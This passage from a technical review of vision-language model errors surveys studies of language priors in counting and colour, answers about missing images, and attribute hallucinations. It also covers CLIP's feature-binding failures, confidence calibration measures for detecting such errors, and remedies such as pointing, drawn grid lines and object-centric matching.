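The best evidence for the language prior comes from counting. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a stripe to the Adidas logo. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were those the researchers had predicted from common knowledge or the rest of the picture. With three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, accuracy was 2.12%, and 94.14% of the wrong answers gave the normal number of legs.

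Wrong counts are not binding errors, so these results show that models often make false statements for other reasons. One of the tasks may still involve binding. The researchers drew grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a pattern, then changed one cell and asked how many marks it had. The models were right 22.44% of the time, and 56.02% of their wrong answers fitted the pattern. The researchers invented these grids, so the models can't have memorised them. The models may have expected the pattern to continue, or they may have made a binding error by reading a neighbouring cell. Cells at the same distance from the edge had the same number of marks, so both mistakes would often give the same answer.

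Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the vision encoder of a small version of LLaVA-OneVision to find out whether the encoder had missed the extra legs. The probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.26% of the time. The full model was right 49.71% of the time, about the same as guessing, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. But the model also distinguished four plain rectangles from five only 65.52% of the time, although a probe was right 99.42% of the time. Rectangles have no usual number, so the prior can't be the model's only problem with counting.

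In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in 16 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5% on edited ones, such as a rabbit with four ears. The usual count made up 77% of the errors on edited pictures. People answered correctly for 97.5% of the edited pictures. The models answered without reasoning first, but turning on reasoning for four of them raised accuracy by only 3.8 points. Models gave the usual number more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of the time) than when there was an extra one (22% to 36%).

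Recognising the object seems to trigger the prior even when the question doesn't name the object. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words such as "parrot" with "animal", the results hardly changed. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy rose by 4.3 points. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that hiding the image tokens that suggest the usual answer improved accuracy more than hiding random ones. The term "language prior" is therefore slightly misleading, because the image can also trigger the prior.

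### Why colours may be different

Models seem to rely more on the image when the question is about colour. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five open models pictures of single objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. When asked what colour "this strawberry" was, the models named the visible colour at least 86% of the time. They did worse when asked what colour a strawberry usually is, answering correctly only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time, because they tended to name the colour in the picture.

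The researchers then switched off the attention heads (2.5% to 4.8% of the total) that seemed to supply the usual colour. This changed 68% to 96% of the answers about usual colours to the visible colour, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers about visible colours to the usual colour. The models apparently gave the visible colour unless these heads changed the answer.

This evidence has two weaknesses. The recoloured objects were easy to see, because the dataset described in *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) started from objects on white backgrounds and used colours clearly different from the usual ones. For the experiments on attention heads, Lietzow and colleagues also kept only the pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly, which excludes every case in which the prior had overridden the visible colour.

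How strong the prior is should also depend on the object. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) derive how much worse a model does on its training objective if it ignores the image *V* and answers from the question *Q* alone:

loss without the image − lowest possible loss = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds about the answer *A*. Suppose 95% of the lemons in the training pictures are yellow and the rest are green. Ignoring the image then adds only 0.29 bits to the average loss on a question about a lemon's colour. If cups come in eight equally common colours, it adds 3 bits. Training therefore favours using the image much more strongly for cups than for lemons. The cars, cups and clothes in InstaBind-Lite have no single usual colour, so the prior is a poor explanation for most of the swapped colours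 in that test.

### Answers about images that nobody supplied

Binding errors can't explain why a model describes an image it never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without attaching the images, such as what type of fracture was visible in an X-ray. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that researchers commonly use in tests, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

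Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six standard benchmarks, and four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. Much of the models' usual accuracy on these benchmarks may therefore come from recall or inference from the question. But a model that can answer without an image may still use one when it is available, and the researchers do not claim otherwise.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested blank and mismatched images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the image supported the question for 73.9% of blank images, 37.5% of wrong images of the same general kind, and 23.7% of images from an unrelated field. These figures are probably too high, because the automated judge flagged more answers than human checkers did.

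The researchers blame the training data, which never include a question with a missing image and so never reward a model for declining. In one experiment that supports this, further training on ordinary pairs of questions and images raised the overall rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. When they added blank and wrong images with instructions to decline, the rate fell to 6.1%, but the model also refused 22.2% of questions about valid images.

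Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage Probes* that a model may produce such answers either by relying on the text alone or by forming a false internal picture and describing it. They present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence is indirect. They labelled an answer as a likely mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. This could also happen when the model had used the image but the answer was easy to guess.

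### Details that are too small to make out

Some errors probably start with poor vision. In Vo and colleagues' tests, models counted the parts of altered shoe logos correctly 17.57% of the time, but those of car logos only 0.44%. The logo on a car takes up much less of the picture. A model that can't make out the logo's parts may recognise the brand from the car and give the usual number. Resizing the whole picture made little difference, which is some evidence against this explanation, but enlarging just the logo would be a better test.

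Ferdous's severely darkened food photographs are a clearer case of missing detail, because the same model recognised almost all of the food in the clean versions.

### False "yes" answers about attributes

*When Visual Signals Mislead* tries to separate the prior, the visual evidence and the final decision. The researchers asked three small open models yes-or-no questions about colours, materials and states, such as whether a jacket was leather. They analysed 10,791 answers to questions for which the right answer was "no", so every error was a false "yes". They ran each question with the photograph and again with a plain grey image, and recorded how far the model's score for "yes" exceeded its score for "no":

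*δ*_vis = score(yes | photograph) − score(no | photograph)

*δ*_prior = score(yes | grey image) − score(no | grey image)

*δ*_vis is called the visual signal and *δ*_prior the prior. If *δ*_vis is 0.5 and *δ*_prior is 2, the model answers "yes", even though seeing the photograph made that answer less likely.

False "yes" answers had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.84 with the visual signal, *δ*_vis, and 0.07 to 0.18 with the prior, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that the prior does not drive most of these errors. But the first correlation is nearly guaranteed, because a model answers "yes" exactly when *δ*_vis is above zero. As the example shows, *δ*_vis also includes whatever the prior contributes.

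The low correlation for the prior is more informative, but a grey image reveals only the expectations that come from the question. If recognising an object triggers the prior, as the counting studies suggest, this method counts the effect as part of the visual signal. It also counts binding errors as part of that signal. For example, a model might call a denim jacket leather because there is a leather sofa behind it. The researchers did not check whether the false attributes belonged to other objects.

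The researchers assign causes by type of attribute and do not estimate what share of the errors each cause produced. For colours and states, they think the visual evidence usually supports the correct answer but the model says "yes" too easily. For materials, they think the evidence is weak or supports the wrong answer by the time the model responds. The published error rates imply that about 72% of the false answers concerned colours and states and 28% concerned materials. These percentages would be the shares of the two causes only if every error had the cause assigned to its type, and they also depend on how many questions of each type the researchers asked.

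Their remedy for colours and states is to accept a "yes" only if

*δ*_vis − *γ* *δ*_prior > 0

where *γ* sets the size of the correction. They compared it with two methods designed to suppress the prior. VCD contrasts the model's output with its output for a distorted picture, and ICD does something similar with altered instructions. The table gives the results for colour questions in per cent. The last column follows from the published accuracies.

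| Model | False "yes", no remedy | With correction | With VCD | With ICD | Correct "yes", no remedy → correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.8 | 22.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 84 → 72 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 31.6 | 15.4 | 35.6 | 35.6 | 84 → 67 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2 | 29.8 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 83 → 67 |

According to a second table in the paper, VCD and ICD did not change the false "yes" rates for colour in either version.

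The correction did better, but mostly by making the models answer "no" more often. Qwen's correct and false "yes" answers fell by about the same number of percentage points, and overall accuracy rose by only 1 to 3 points across the three models. Because the correction subtracts the measured prior, its success is hardly evidence that the prior doesn't matter. The more the models leaned towards "yes" for a colour with the grey image, the more false answers that colour tended to produce, with a correlation of 0.42 across 49 colour words. The prior seems to contribute to errors about colour, even if it can't predict individual ones.

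For materials, the correction made no difference to Qwen or InternVL. Some of the apparent errors were disputes about labels, since 18 of 20 false answers about steel concerned objects that did look metallic. Qwen still answered wrongly about rubber, paper and leather 26% to 44% of the time. A probe at layer 28 of Qwen's 36 layers could reduce false "yes" answers about materials by 10.8 points, but it missed 5.6 points more of the true ones. The encoder had therefore captured at least some of the detail, but the last layers did not use it.

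Two other remedies worked for materials. Training a small add-on for each of the six worst words cut Qwen's average false "yes" rate for those words from 38.1% to 23.9%. Having the model decline to answer about materials with a weak signal cut its false "yes" rate for all materials from 15.7% to 10.2%, but left 14.2% of the questions unanswered.

### The purple lemon

*When are Lemons Purple?* (Yamada, Tang and colleagues, 2022) shows how a learned association can look like a binding error. The researchers tested CLIP on pictures of one or two fruits or vegetables in their natural colours, such as a lemon and an eggplant. CLIP had to complete the sentence "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with one of five colours. It was right 92.9% of the time when the picture had one object. When there were two, it was right only 1.1% of the time and chose the other object's colour 93.2% of the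 time.

If CLIP had only lost track of which colour belonged to which object, it should have been right about half the time. Yamada and colleagues suggest that the word "lemon" already implies yellow, so adding "purple" describes more of the picture because it also covers the eggplant. When they tested CLIP on unnaturally coloured objects, which have no such associations, it chose the right colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time. The failure to bind made both colours possible answers, and with natural colours the association between eggplants and purple determined which one CLIP chose.

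The finding applies mainly to models that match pictures with captions. OFA, a model the researchers describe as trained only to generate text, was right 85.5% of the time with natural colours and named the other object's colour 7.8% of the time.

Further training on ordinary questions about photographs changed the kind of errors CLIP made. When objects had unnatural colours, one retrained version was right 21.6% of the time and chose the other object's colour only 7.7% of the time. In the remaining 71% of cases, it named a colour that neither object had. The researchers think it had learned which colours objects usually have. Its binding errors had become rare, but apparently because it was relying on this language prior.

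### Swapping the colours

An image of a purple lemon beside a green pepper can help distinguish between most of these explanations. If a model says the lemon is yellow, the prior is the most likely cause. An answer of "green" suggests a binding error, and "blue" suggests that the model misread the purple or guessed. The researcher then swaps the two colours and asks the same question.

| What the model does | Purple lemon, green pepper | Green lemon, purple pepper |
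|---|---|---|
| Reads the lemon correctly | Purple | Green |
| Follows the language prior | Yellow | Yellow |
| Takes the pepper's colour | Green | Purple |
| Misreads purple as blue | Blue | Green, but it calls the pepper blue |
| Favours the word "green" | Green | Green |
| Detects both colours and guesses between them | Purple or green | Purple or green |

The second picture is needed mainly to identify the model that is biased toward the word "green". That model's answer to the first picture looks like a binding error, and only the swap shows that the answer does not depend on the pepper.

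The test needs many pairs of pictures, because most of these faults would occur only some of the time. If a model answers "green" for 20% of the purple lemons and "purple" for 20% of the green ones, it is probably mixing up the two objects. If the second figure is only 2%, the model may be biased towards the word "green", or it may have the kind of association that misled CLIP, since green peppers are much more common than purple ones. It could also have mistaken the lemon for a lime. Repeating the test with blue and pink, which are unusual for both objects, would remove most of these complications.

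Showing the lemon alone would help too. If "yellow" comes from the prior and "blue" from misreading, both answers should remain about as common as before, while "green" should become rare if it came from the pepper. None of the studies above ran the whole test on a current model. Yamada and colleagues came closest with their unnaturally coloured pairs, and CLIP's answers to those pairs fit the last row of the table.

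Even the full test can't always assign an error to a single cause, because the faults can combine. A model that fails to bind each colour to its object may use the prior to choose between the colours, so it would tend to get a yellow banana beside a red cup right and a red banana beside a yellow cup wrong. Both the failed binding and the prior contributed to the error if the model would have identified the red banana's colour correctly without the cup, and would have answered "red" half the time without the prior.

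## How confident models are when they misassign a feature

Swapping the colours of two objects can show that a model took "red" from the wrong cup, but not what probability the model gave to "blue", the correct colour. Catching binding errors by looking for low confidence requires that probability too.

### Calibration and its measures

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

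ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in group *b*, and *N* is the total. Suppose a model answers 20 questions about colours:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 20 points |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15.

Another model might state 60% for all 20 answers and also get 12 right. Its ECE would be 0, but its confidence would be useless for finding the eight wrong answers. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model that always states 60% would score 0.5. The table has 12 × 8 = 96 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer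 has higher confidence in 35 of them and the same confidence in 46, so the AUROC is (35 + 23) / 96 = 0.60.

ECE and AUROC don't depend on the kind of error. Both would be the same whether the three wrong answers at 90% confidence were swapped colours and the five at 60% were misread shades, or the other way round. A well-calibrated model could therefore still be very confident in all its binding errors.

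AUROC works for any numerical measure of confidence, while ECE needs one on a scale from 0 to 1. Besides using answer probability and stated confidence, researchers can sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. Semantic entropy does this by grouping answers with the same meaning and calculating −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each group's share. Ten "red" answers give 0 bits, while seven "red" and three "blue" answers give 0.88 bits.

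### How informative stated confidence is

In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) had models state their confidence in their answers on 13 benchmarks, mostly of mathematical and visual reasoning. They then trained the models to answer correctly and to state confidence that matched their accuracy. The table shows the averages before and after training.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
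| Qwen3-VL-4B | 51.6% → 72.7% | 0.524 → 0.763 | 0.421 → 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.0% → 76.1% | 0.553 → 0.764 | 0.401 → 0.071 |

Before training, stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Severe overconfidence, which Xiao and colleagues blame for the high ECE, can't fully explain it. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 91.0% of the time on CLEVR, a benchmark with computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Even if it had stated 100% confidence every time, its ECE would have been only 0.09, but the published figure is 0.332. The model must have stated low confidence for many right answers, unless the scoring program failed to read some of the confidence figures.

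CLEVR is the benchmark most similar to the binding tests with drawn scenes. Before training, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 92.0% of its questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.025 and an AUROC of 0.517. Its stated confidence was close to its accuracy on average but barely distinguished correct answers from errors. A model that is as sure of a swapped colour as of a correct one would be expected to show this pattern, but the errors could also have been miscounts, and there were few of them. Training raised the AUROC to 0.797.

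The trained models state a separate confidence in their description of the picture. There were no labels for whether each description was right, so Xiao and colleagues trained this figure to follow a substitute:

visual certainty = log(*D*) − log(*H*)

*D* measures how much the model's word probabilities change when 80% of the image patches are hidden, and *H* is the average entropy of the words in the description. A measure combining the two distinguished correct from incorrect captions with an AUROC of 0.746, but it may be a poor guide to binding errors. A swapped colour comes from the image, so hiding the image should change its probability (high *D*), and if the model assigns nearly all its probability to that colour, *H* is low. Training would then reward high visual confidence in a binding error, although a separate penalty for confident wrong answers would counteract this.

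In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on what it has written. They replaced the model's description of the picture with a different one, left the rest of the response unchanged, and compared the probabilities of the possible confidence scores before and after. These probabilities barely changed in about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-VL-4B and in 82% to 90% for the version trained by Xiao and colleagues. When they replaced only the final answer, the probabilities barely changed in 58% to 72% of comparisons for Qwen3-VL-4B and in 78% to 89% for the trained version.

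Unchanged confidence isn't always a mistake, because two different descriptions can both be accurate. It is harder to justify when the answers differ, since normally at most one can be right. Yang and colleagues also hid increasing amounts of the models' reasoning. Confidence fell slightly at first, then rose when all of the reasoning was hidden. These experiments suggest that a model could call a bowl red or blue and state much the same confidence either way, though they used mathematical questions about images and didn't test binding directly.

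### Whether anyone has measured it for binding errors

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open models to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether its answer would be wrong. They used 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. Averaged across models, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.878 for questions about objects, 0.804 for attributes and 0.708 for relations.

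These scores are for trained detectors, which can pick up signals that the model's own confidence doesn't reflect. A detector could also score well partly by recognising which benchmark a question came from, since some benchmarks are harder than others. The scores for objects and attributes may also be swapped, because the paper's text describes 34.9% of the questions as object-related and 16.2% as attribute-related, while its tables reverse these figures.

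*GLSim* (2025) tested error detectors on captions for 500 COCO photographs, using GPT-4o to label the errors. A baseline that uses a confidence value from inside the model scored 70 to 74 out of 100 at detecting wrong attributes and 62 to 69 at detecting wrong relations. The wrong-attribute category includes errors other than binding errors. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes errors about objects from errors about relations, but it doesn't isolate binding errors either.

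*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of uncertainty measures. One part uses 462 questions about attributes, counts, existence and relations in CLEVR scenes. The researchers altered the pictures, for example with blur or noise, or scrambled the questions, and then tested whether the measures could distinguish answers that became wrong from those that stayed right. The median AUROC was 0.72 for semantic entropy, 0.71 for the probability of the whole answer, and 0.49 for a self-check in which the model judges whether its own answer is true.

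These medians combine all four kinds of question, and many of the errors were probably recognition failures. Noise alone turned 40.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about attributes from right to wrong. Its errors on unaltered pictures, where it got 22% of the 127 attribute questions wrong, are more useful for studying binding. CLEVR lists every object in each scene, so researchers could check which of those wrong answers matched another object and how uncertain the model was about them.

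None of these studies reports confidence for binding errors separately. Xu and colleagues identify binding errors in InstaBind-Lite, but none of their metrics measures confidence. They also made the models' output as repeatable as they could, so their results can't be used to measure agreement between samples. It is therefore untested whether models give high probabilities or high stated confidence to binding errors in particular. The evidence does show that models often state such errors without hedging.

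### Early selection or late competition

The experiments on models' internal states suggest two ways a model could come to call the blue bowl red, and its confidence should differ greatly between them. The account below is an inference from those experiments, since nobody has measured confidence for this purpose.

In late competition, both colours reach the final layers and red narrowly wins. If only these two words are in play, the probability of "red" depends on the difference *d* between their scores:

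*P*(red) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

A logit difference of 0.3 gives "red" a probability of 57% and "blue" 43%. Ten samples at these probabilities would all be "red" only about 0.4% of the time, so the model's uncertainty would be easy to see.

In early selection, the model selects a location for the cup in its middle layers and then reads the colour at that location. Blue hardly reaches the final layers. The score for "red" might then exceed the score for "blue" by 6, which gives "red" a probability of 99.8%, and ten samples would all be "red" about 98% of the time. The answer probability would reflect how clearly the model had read a colour, but not whether it had read it from the right object.

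Assouel and colleagues showed that early selection is possible by swapping position IDs, which made models name the wrong object's colour. But they caused those errors on purpose, and their figures are counts of answers, which don't show how probable each answer was.

There is also some evidence for late competition. Savietto and colleagues found smaller differences between answer scores when colours had overlapping vectors, although the task was to compare shades. Wang and colleagues made the competition explicit by editing 131 questions about CLEVR scenes so that more than one object fitted. For example, they shortened "What shape is the yellow metal object?" to "What shape is the metal object?" for a scene with a metal cube and a metal sphere. Disagreement between samples rose for 87.5% of these questions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 78.9% with Gemma 4 12B. After control edits that left only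 one possible object, it rose for 59% and 51%, where 50% would mean no effect.

Part of this increase came from answers that listed all the matching objects, which is a sensible response to an ambiguous question. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 79% of its samples for the attribute questions. The experiment shows that a model's answers can reveal doubt when two objects fit the question. In a binding error only one object fits, and the model may never have treated the other as an alternative.

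Even real ambiguity about which object a question means can be hard to detect. Wang and colleagues also used questions about photographs taken by blind people. In 122 of these questions, the uncertainty came from the combination of image and text, and in 113 of those 122, it was unclear what the question referred to. For eight of nine models, semantic entropy was worse at distinguishing these 122 questions from clear ones than at detecting poor photographs or badly worded questions. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the AUROC was 0.75 for the 122 questions, 0.81 for poor photographs and 0.83 for badly worded questions.

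One mechanism can also lead to the other. If the model's attention is split between the cup and the bowl, it passes on some of both colours, which then compete at the end. Models that reason in writing may write down which object they have selected. Sampling can then change the selection itself, so even early errors might vary from one attempt to the next.

InstaBind-Lite would be a good dataset for deciding between the two. Qwen2.5-VL-7B made about 620 misbindings on the dataset's colour questions, and because the model is open, researchers can read the probability it gives to every colour word. The most useful cases would be those where the model names a neighbouring object's colour in the full photograph but the right colour in a crop, since this excludes many of the errors that match a neighbour's colour by coincidence.

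| Measurement | Late competition | Early selection |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong colour | Clearly lower than for right answers | About the same as for right answers |
| Second most likely colour | Usually the target's real colour | Often some other colour |
| Ten samples | A mix of the two colours | Nearly all the same |

Researchers should look at the whole distribution of probabilities, because an average of 0.75 could mean that every misbinding was moderately uncertain, or that half were near 0.5 and half near 1. Low probabilities would be ambiguous, because a model that detects both colours and guesses between them would produce the same split as late competition. High probabilities would count against guessing only if the same model gives lower ones when it has to guess, and the small models that Ferdous tested on darkened photographs often didn't do so.

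Researchers can't tell from the table where an error started. To find out, they could insert the correct position signal into the middle layers, as Assouel and colleagues did for scenes with many shared features. If this corrected the high-confidence errors without changing the colours, early selection would be the best explanation.

### Why asking again may not help

Asking the model again is a common way to check an answer, but it is unlikely to reveal an error that comes from early selection, because the model processes the same picture in the same way each time. Ordinary sampling only adds randomness when the model chooses each word, after it has selected the wrong object.

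Text-only models make many errors that are stable in this way. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong and separated the errors that recurred every time from those that varied. Using four models and two sets of factual questions, they tested how well different methods distinguished each kind of error from correct answers.

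| Method | AUROC, errors that varied | AUROC, errors that came up every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Answer probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-check | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

The fall for semantic entropy is nearly guaranteed, because Tan and colleagues defined stable errors as those where all the samples agreed. The other two rows are better evidence, because the definition didn't require probability or self-checking to fail too. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied across samples but about as many stable ones, so repeated sampling may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. These results are only an analogy for binding errors, because a false belief about a fact may not have the same cause as a colour read from the wrong place.

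The evidence from images is mixed on whether models repeat their errors. In Liu's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed the same lines each time it read the same view of a grid, which suggests that some visual errors are very stable. But GPT-4V often changed its answers to visual puzzles when asked again, and the AUROC of 0.72 for semantic entropy on altered CLEVR scenes means that many errors there also varied. Damaging a picture makes a model more likely to be unsure, however, so sampling may be worse at detecting binding errors in clear photographs.

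Self-review has the same weakness as sampling if the model selects the wrong object again when it checks. It is also sensitive to wording: when Wang and colleagues added an instruction to answer with a short phrase, the AUROC of Gemma 4 12B's self-check for detecting poor photographs rose from 0.29 to 0.79. Expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning aren't a reliable sign either. Yang and colleagues measured stated confidence before and after phrases such as "let me recheck" and found no systematic fall, though some of those rechecks may have fixed a mistake, which should raise confidence.

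A model may also review its answer without using the picture. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) gave models misleading reasoning to continue from and found that they occasionally corrected it, though often from general knowledge. One correction relied on the fact that a kite is usually high in the sky, so it is unlikely to be lower than a volleyball. This kind of check could catch a model calling a banana blue because of a nearby blue cup. It would not catch a model calling a blue bowl red, since bowls can be either colour, and it could lead the model to change a correct report of a kite lying on the ground.

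## What reduces or catches binding errors

Binding errors may not come with low confidence, so researchers have also tried to prevent them. These remedies test the theory that objects interfere with one another because a model processes them together. If that is right, separating the objects should help, and it should help most where features can be swapped. A remedy that raises every score equally provides little evidence about binding.

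### Pointing at one object at a time

Molmo, a family of open vision-language models, learned in training to point to objects by writing each one's coordinates before describing it. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether Molmo-7B also attends to one object at a time, which the coordinates in its output don't guarantee. As the model counted objects, they compared the centre of its attention with each pair of coordinates it wrote. The two matched most closely in layer 19. When they replaced that layer's attention for one object with its attention for another, the output shifted towards the second object's coordinates. A few attention heads in that layer had a clear effect, and the researchers call them search heads.

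The same replacements suggest that Molmo keeps a record of how far it has got. If it is about to point at the third object and receives the attention for the sixth, it continues with the seventh and skips those in between. If it is about to point at the sixth and receives the attention for the third, it still goes on to the sixth and the ones after it.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has similar heads, and its accuracy fell substantially when the researchers hid the image from a few of them. The internal vectors of LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3 12B, like Qwen's, resembled a shared code more than a combined one (correlations of 0.83 against 0.56 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.62 against 0.46 for Gemma). After Qwen learned to point, it attended much less to distractors and more to the target. The interference theory predicts this change, but it could also be a by-product of better searching.

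Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether pointing prevents errors by training one version of Qwen to answer directly and another to first give each object's coordinates, shape and colour. The search task used pictures of 50 coloured letters, with at most one target during training. Both versions were almost perfect at finding a single target, even when its combination of colour and letter had not been a target in training. Only the pointing version stayed accurate when there was more than one target.

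This result doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that pointing eliminates binding errors. The direct version did as well as the pointing version with one target among 49 distractors, where mix-ups should be most likely. It failed when the task should have been easier, probably because it had learned a shortcut that works only for a single target, as the researchers also suspect. Some test pictures contained 50 targets and no distractors, so a distractor's features can't have caused the wrong answers there.

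In the counting task, the training pictures had at most 10 objects and the test pictures had 11 to 15. The pointing version still counted well, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% for larger counts. The direct version may have failed because every answer in its training was 10 or lower, so it learned never to give a higher number. The pointing version numbers its coordinates as it goes, so it only has to copy the last number.

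In a comparison of several list formats, numbered lists that had dots in place of the coordinates, or that described each object before locating it, did worse than lists that gave the coordinates first. Numbering alone therefore can't explain the benefit, and it seems to matter that the model locates each object before naming its features. Researchers could also use the lists to test binding directly, by counting how often an object is listed with another object's colour, but the published scores cover only the final answers.

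Pointing also has a practical limit, because each training example needs a correct list of coordinates. A program that draws the scene can write this list, but Haputhanthri and colleagues think the method is unlikely to be feasible for a broad range of tasks. They suggest looking for a way to train models without such lists, as developers already do for written reasoning. On photographs, both versions struggled even with counts they had seen in training, despite 21,699 training examples.

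### Lines and symbols drawn on the picture

Drawing on the picture is a way to make a model go through it in order with fewer resources. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi and colleagues added three horizontal lines, numbered the four rows, and told the models to scan the picture row by row. The table shows average results without and with the lines. The search score combines accuracy on pictures with a target (*a*) and without one (*b*) as 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), so a model that always answers "no" scores 0.

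| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, flat drawings (0 to 1) | 0.48 → 0.73 | 0.34 → 0.66 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.40 |
| Counting, flat drawings | 12.0% → 38.8% | 8.5% → 10.7% | 6.3% → 19.1% | 5.8% → 40.8% |
| Description, flat drawings (edits needed) | 1.94 → 1.62 | 3.01 → 2.20 | 3.65 → 4.39 | 8.12 → 7.39 |
| Counting, photographs | 29.8% → 35.7% | 2.1% → 6.4% | 29.2% → 31.7% | 18.9% → 17.3% |
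| Spatial relations, photographs | 69.4% → 77.4% | 37.4% → 46.2% | 58.7% → 66.8% | 80.1% → 77.0% |

The lines helped most with search and counting. Gains were smaller for scene description, the task where a swapped colour would show up, and Llama 4 got worse at it. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step without the lines did not help as much on any task.

Qwen's large gain in counting is suspicious. With the lines, it was right for 45% of pictures with 12 objects, 59% with 16 and 77% with 20, but only 13% with 14 and 10% with 18. The numbers it got right most often are multiples of four, and the picture had four rows, so Qwen may have answered as if every row held the same number of objects. GPT-4o's results show no such pattern.

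Izadi and colleagues also tried other line layouts with GPT-4o. Rows, columns and a grid all raised the search score from 0.48 to between 0.72 and 0.76. But only rows improved GPT-4o's descriptions, which needed 1.81 edits on average without lines, 1.61 with rows, 2.00 with columns and 2.43 with a grid. If the lines worked by keeping objects apart, the grid should have helped most, because it leaves the fewest objects in each compartment. Removing the row numbers cut counting accuracy from 31.6% to 19.1%. For counting and description, the lines seem to help mainly by giving the model an order to follow.

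Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, studied what such marks do inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They labelled four rows with the symbols &, $, # and @, put one object in each row, and asked questions such as what was in row @. Then they moved an object's internal vectors from one picture into a different row of another. When they moved a green square's vectors from row @ to row &, the model still named a green square when asked about row @. Its answers followed the original symbol 98% of the time, and 86% of the time when the second picture had an entirely different set of symbols.

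An object's image tokens therefore encode which symbol is beside it, which gives the model another way to find the object. This works much like the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found in text, except that the ID depends on the symbol. The experiment doesn't show that the symbols prevent swapped features, because the model answered every question correctly before the researchers intervened.

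A test with longer descriptions comes closer. Hasani and colleagues had Qwen describe pictures of up to 20 objects. The objects came in seven shapes and five colours, and no two in a picture had the same combination. The symbols were in the picture, in the prompt, or in both. The table gives the results for 20 objects, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

| Symbols | Listed items that were correct | Objects found | Approximate number of items listed |
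|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 45% | 64 |
| Prompt only | 29% | 57% | 39 |
| Picture only | 39% | 42% | 22 |
| Both | 65% | 59% | 18 |

Only 35 combinations exist, so without symbols the model must have repeated itself or used names from outside the set. Much of the improvement probably came from shorter lists, because the share of objects the model found rose far less than the share of listed items that were correct. Even with both kinds of symbol, about a third of the listed items were wrong. Some of those may be binding errors, but the scores don't separate them from other mistakes.

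The symbols also reduced mentions of absent objects in descriptions of photographs. For GPT-4o, the share of mentioned objects that were absent fell from 6.4% to 5.8%, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 8.6% to 7.3%. Mentions of absent objects are unsupported answers, so the result has little bearing on binding.

### Comparing pictures and captions object by object

The remedies above change how a model goes through a picture. Assouel, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *Object-centric Binding in Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining*, instead changed how CLIP compares a picture with a caption. Their version, OC-CLIP, first uses a language model to split the caption into objects and relations, such as "red apple", "blue car" and "to the left of". Each object gets its own vector, called a slot, which collects information from the image patches. The slots compete for each patch:

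weight of a slot for a patch = *e*^score / (sum of *e*^score over all slots)

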